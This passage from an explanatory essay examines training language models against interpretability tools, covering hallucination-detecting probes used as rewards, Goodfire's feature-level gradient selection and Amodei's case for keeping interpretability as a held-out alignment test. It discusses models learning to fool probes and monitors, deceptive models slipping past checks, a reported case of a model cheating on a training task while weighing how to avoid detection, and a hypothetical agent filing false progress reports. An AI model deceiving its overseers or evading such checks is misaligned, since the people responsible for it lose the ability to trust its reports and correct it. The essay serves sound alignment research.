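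The probes were also better than Gemma itself at choosing among replies. When Prasad and colleagues drew 256 candidate replies from the untrained model, choosing with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the hallucinations than having Gemma grade the candidates from 1 to 10. The model's activity apparently contained information about its mistakes that its grades didn't reflect. This comparison covers only the choice between finished replies, so it doesn't show how well a model would do after training on its own written grades.

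The trained model's general ability barely changed. It scored 73.0% on GSM8K, compared with 72.3% for the original, and 67.2% on MMLU, compared with 69.2%. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. However, the benchmark scores are a weak check for hidden damage. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Prasad and colleagues measured 23.3% for the original model, whereas Google had reported 83.8%. A test set-up that misses so much of a model's ability could also miss a decline in that ability.

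The experiment easily passes the tests of credit and design, since interpretability researchers designed it around the probes. A strict definition of mechanistic interpretability would exclude it, because a probe can work without anyone knowing how the model uses the information. On gain, the experiment improved factual accuracy at low cost in one kind of task. Prasad and colleagues used Gemini both to label the training examples and to measure the result, so an error common to both steps would not show up, although they checked many labels by hand. An independent replication with a different grader would be valuable. They tried only one model, of moderate size, so it is also unclear whether the result holds at other scales.

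The result of the counterfactual test depends on the developer's budget. A large AI company could afford $344,064 for a run like this one, so it would lose little without the probes. A smaller company, or one planning a run a hundred times as long, might be unable to afford the training without them. Prasad and colleagues also want to use feature rewards to shorten a model's code and reasoning without making them worse. If that works, the model would do the same tasks with less compute, which would be a capabilities insight under any reading of the definition.

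### Choosing what a model learns from each text

Goodfire has a larger ambition for training, which it calls *intentional design*. In February 2026, it complained in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that developers train a model, test it, adjust the setup and hope the next run goes better. The company wants to see what a model would learn from each text and let developers accept only part of it.

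Its example is a text in which someone solves simple mathematics problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts makes the model better at mathematics and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire calculates a score for each sparse autoencoder feature *i*:

*s*ᵢ = (1/*T*) Σₜ *a*ᵢₜ (*v*ᵢ · *g*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *v*ᵢ is the feature's direction, *a*ᵢₜ is how active the feature is at token *t*, and *g*ₜ is the gradient in the residual stream at that token. The gradient points in the direction that increases the model's error, so a large negative score means strengthening the feature would make the model better at predicting the text. In this example, both the mathematics and pirate features would have large negative scores.

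Goodfire found that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because training on the text still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. The company says that other algorithms can make the selection work, but that its current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours. In its persona vectors work, Anthropic used a related method, supplying an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights did not have to change to produce it.

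With the data selection that Chen and colleagues tried on induction heads, a developer could only keep, repeat or remove whole texts. If Goodfire can select within a text, it could use data that teaches a valuable skill along with a bad habit. Goodfire expects "a dramatically better return to scale" from this approach, meaning more improvement for the same compute. The pirate example is too simple to support that claim, which concerns capabilities as well as control, because rewriting the solutions in plain English would give the same result. Goodfire accepts this but points out that its method would need no extra data.

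Goodfire denies that it is trying to build a general superintelligence or to make AI systems improve themselves. It wants to extract scientific knowledge from specialised models and to speed up alignment research. But other companies could use a more compute-efficient method for any purpose, so Goodfire's intentions are weak evidence of the method's effects.

### Interpretability as a held-out test

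Amodei bases his warning against training production models on interpretability outputs on an analogy with test data in machine learning. Developers keep some data out of training to test whether a model has learned a general skill or only the training examples. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei proposed that interpretability should be the test set for alignment, with reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar methods as the training set. Training might teach a model to appear aligned, and an internal check is useful because the model has not been trained to pass it.

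Training directly on features or circuits would destroy that independence. Amodei also advised developers not to use the check too often to guide changes during a single training run, since each use passes a little information about the test into training. He expected this information to leak much more slowly than it would through direct training.

Selecting a model because it passes an interpretability check can have a similar effect to training on the check. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, all of them deceptive, and its check misses a deceptive model 5% of the time. If the company tests only one version, it has a 5% chance of releasing a deceptive model. If it keeps testing versions until one passes, the chance rises to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the misses are independent.

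Using interpretability to find faults, as Anthropic did on Opus 4.6, also makes it somewhat less reliable as a test of the model. This hardly matters for language switching, because anyone can see which language a reply is in. It matters more for features that track awareness of being tested. If a company removed every task that activated them, the features might stop activating because the model no longer suspected a test, or because it represented that suspicion in a way the features don't detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct way to check what a model believes about being tested.

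In 2023, Nanda thought it important to practise using interpretability in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and to test whether this works well or just breaks the tools. A developer who refuses to try will not learn which methods fail, or how quickly. His advice is compatible with Amodei's if the practice takes place on research models, since Amodei's warning was about production models.

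Prasad and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. Their main safeguard was to have the reward probe read the activity of the frozen copy. If the probe had read the activity of the model being trained, the model could have raised its score by changing how it represented a false claim while writing the same text. The frozen copy's representations can't change, so the model has to write something different to get a higher reward. It could still learn to write text that the probe scores wrongly, but this is harder when the text must also be legible and relevant.

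The safeguard worked in Prasad and colleagues' tests. Gemini's independent searches confirmed that hallucinations had fallen, and the reward probes chose equally good replies whether they ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. The probes that detected false claims still worked on the trained model, although training had never directly rewarded or penalised their readings. The researchers caution that more training could change this.

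Critics doubt that such results will last. The LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes Goodfire's plan as an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tools researchers use to detect bad thoughts. Such training can teach the model to hide those thoughts instead of dropping them. The discussion also raises the possibility, without settling it, that selecting parts of the gradient is different enough to avoid this problem. Another contributor thought that a good way to connect interpretability with rewards probably exists, but that finding it would require a theory quite unlike Goodfire's current work.

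Goodfire has suggested using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools run at every step, so they must use little compute, and sparse autoencoders would suit that role. A company tests a finished model far less often, so it could use tools that need more compute, such as ones that describe the model's activity in ordinary language, or AI agents that spend days investigating it. Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical. It also concedes that the two sets might share assumptions, such as superposition, so a model that learned to evade one set might also evade the other.

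The hallucination experiment gives limited support to this proposal, because hallucinations are unusually easy to check without examining the model's internals. Gemini could look up a date to see whether the model had it wrong, but it would have no comparable way to check whether a model intends to deceive. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions of its activity showed it considering how to avoid detection. If Anthropic trained a model until such descriptions disappeared, it would need other evidence to tell whether the thoughts had disappeared too.

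Prasad and colleagues propose using a more expensive judge whenever a probe's confidence is low. That would catch some errors and keep most of the savings. But if the model has learned during training to exploit the probe, the probe may give wrong answers with high confidence, which wouldn't trigger the judge.

The commercial case for using probes as rewards is strongest on tasks that are expensive to check by other means, but those are also the tasks where a failing probe is hardest to notice. For example, a company might reward a coding agent when a probe indicates that its progress reports are honest. Suppose that after training, the agent finishes more jobs, customers complain less, and the probe's honesty readings rise. The agent may have become more honest, or it may have learned to write false reports that the probe scores as true. Sales would rise in either case, but without a second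 way to check the reports, the company could no longer tell whether to trust its more capable agent.
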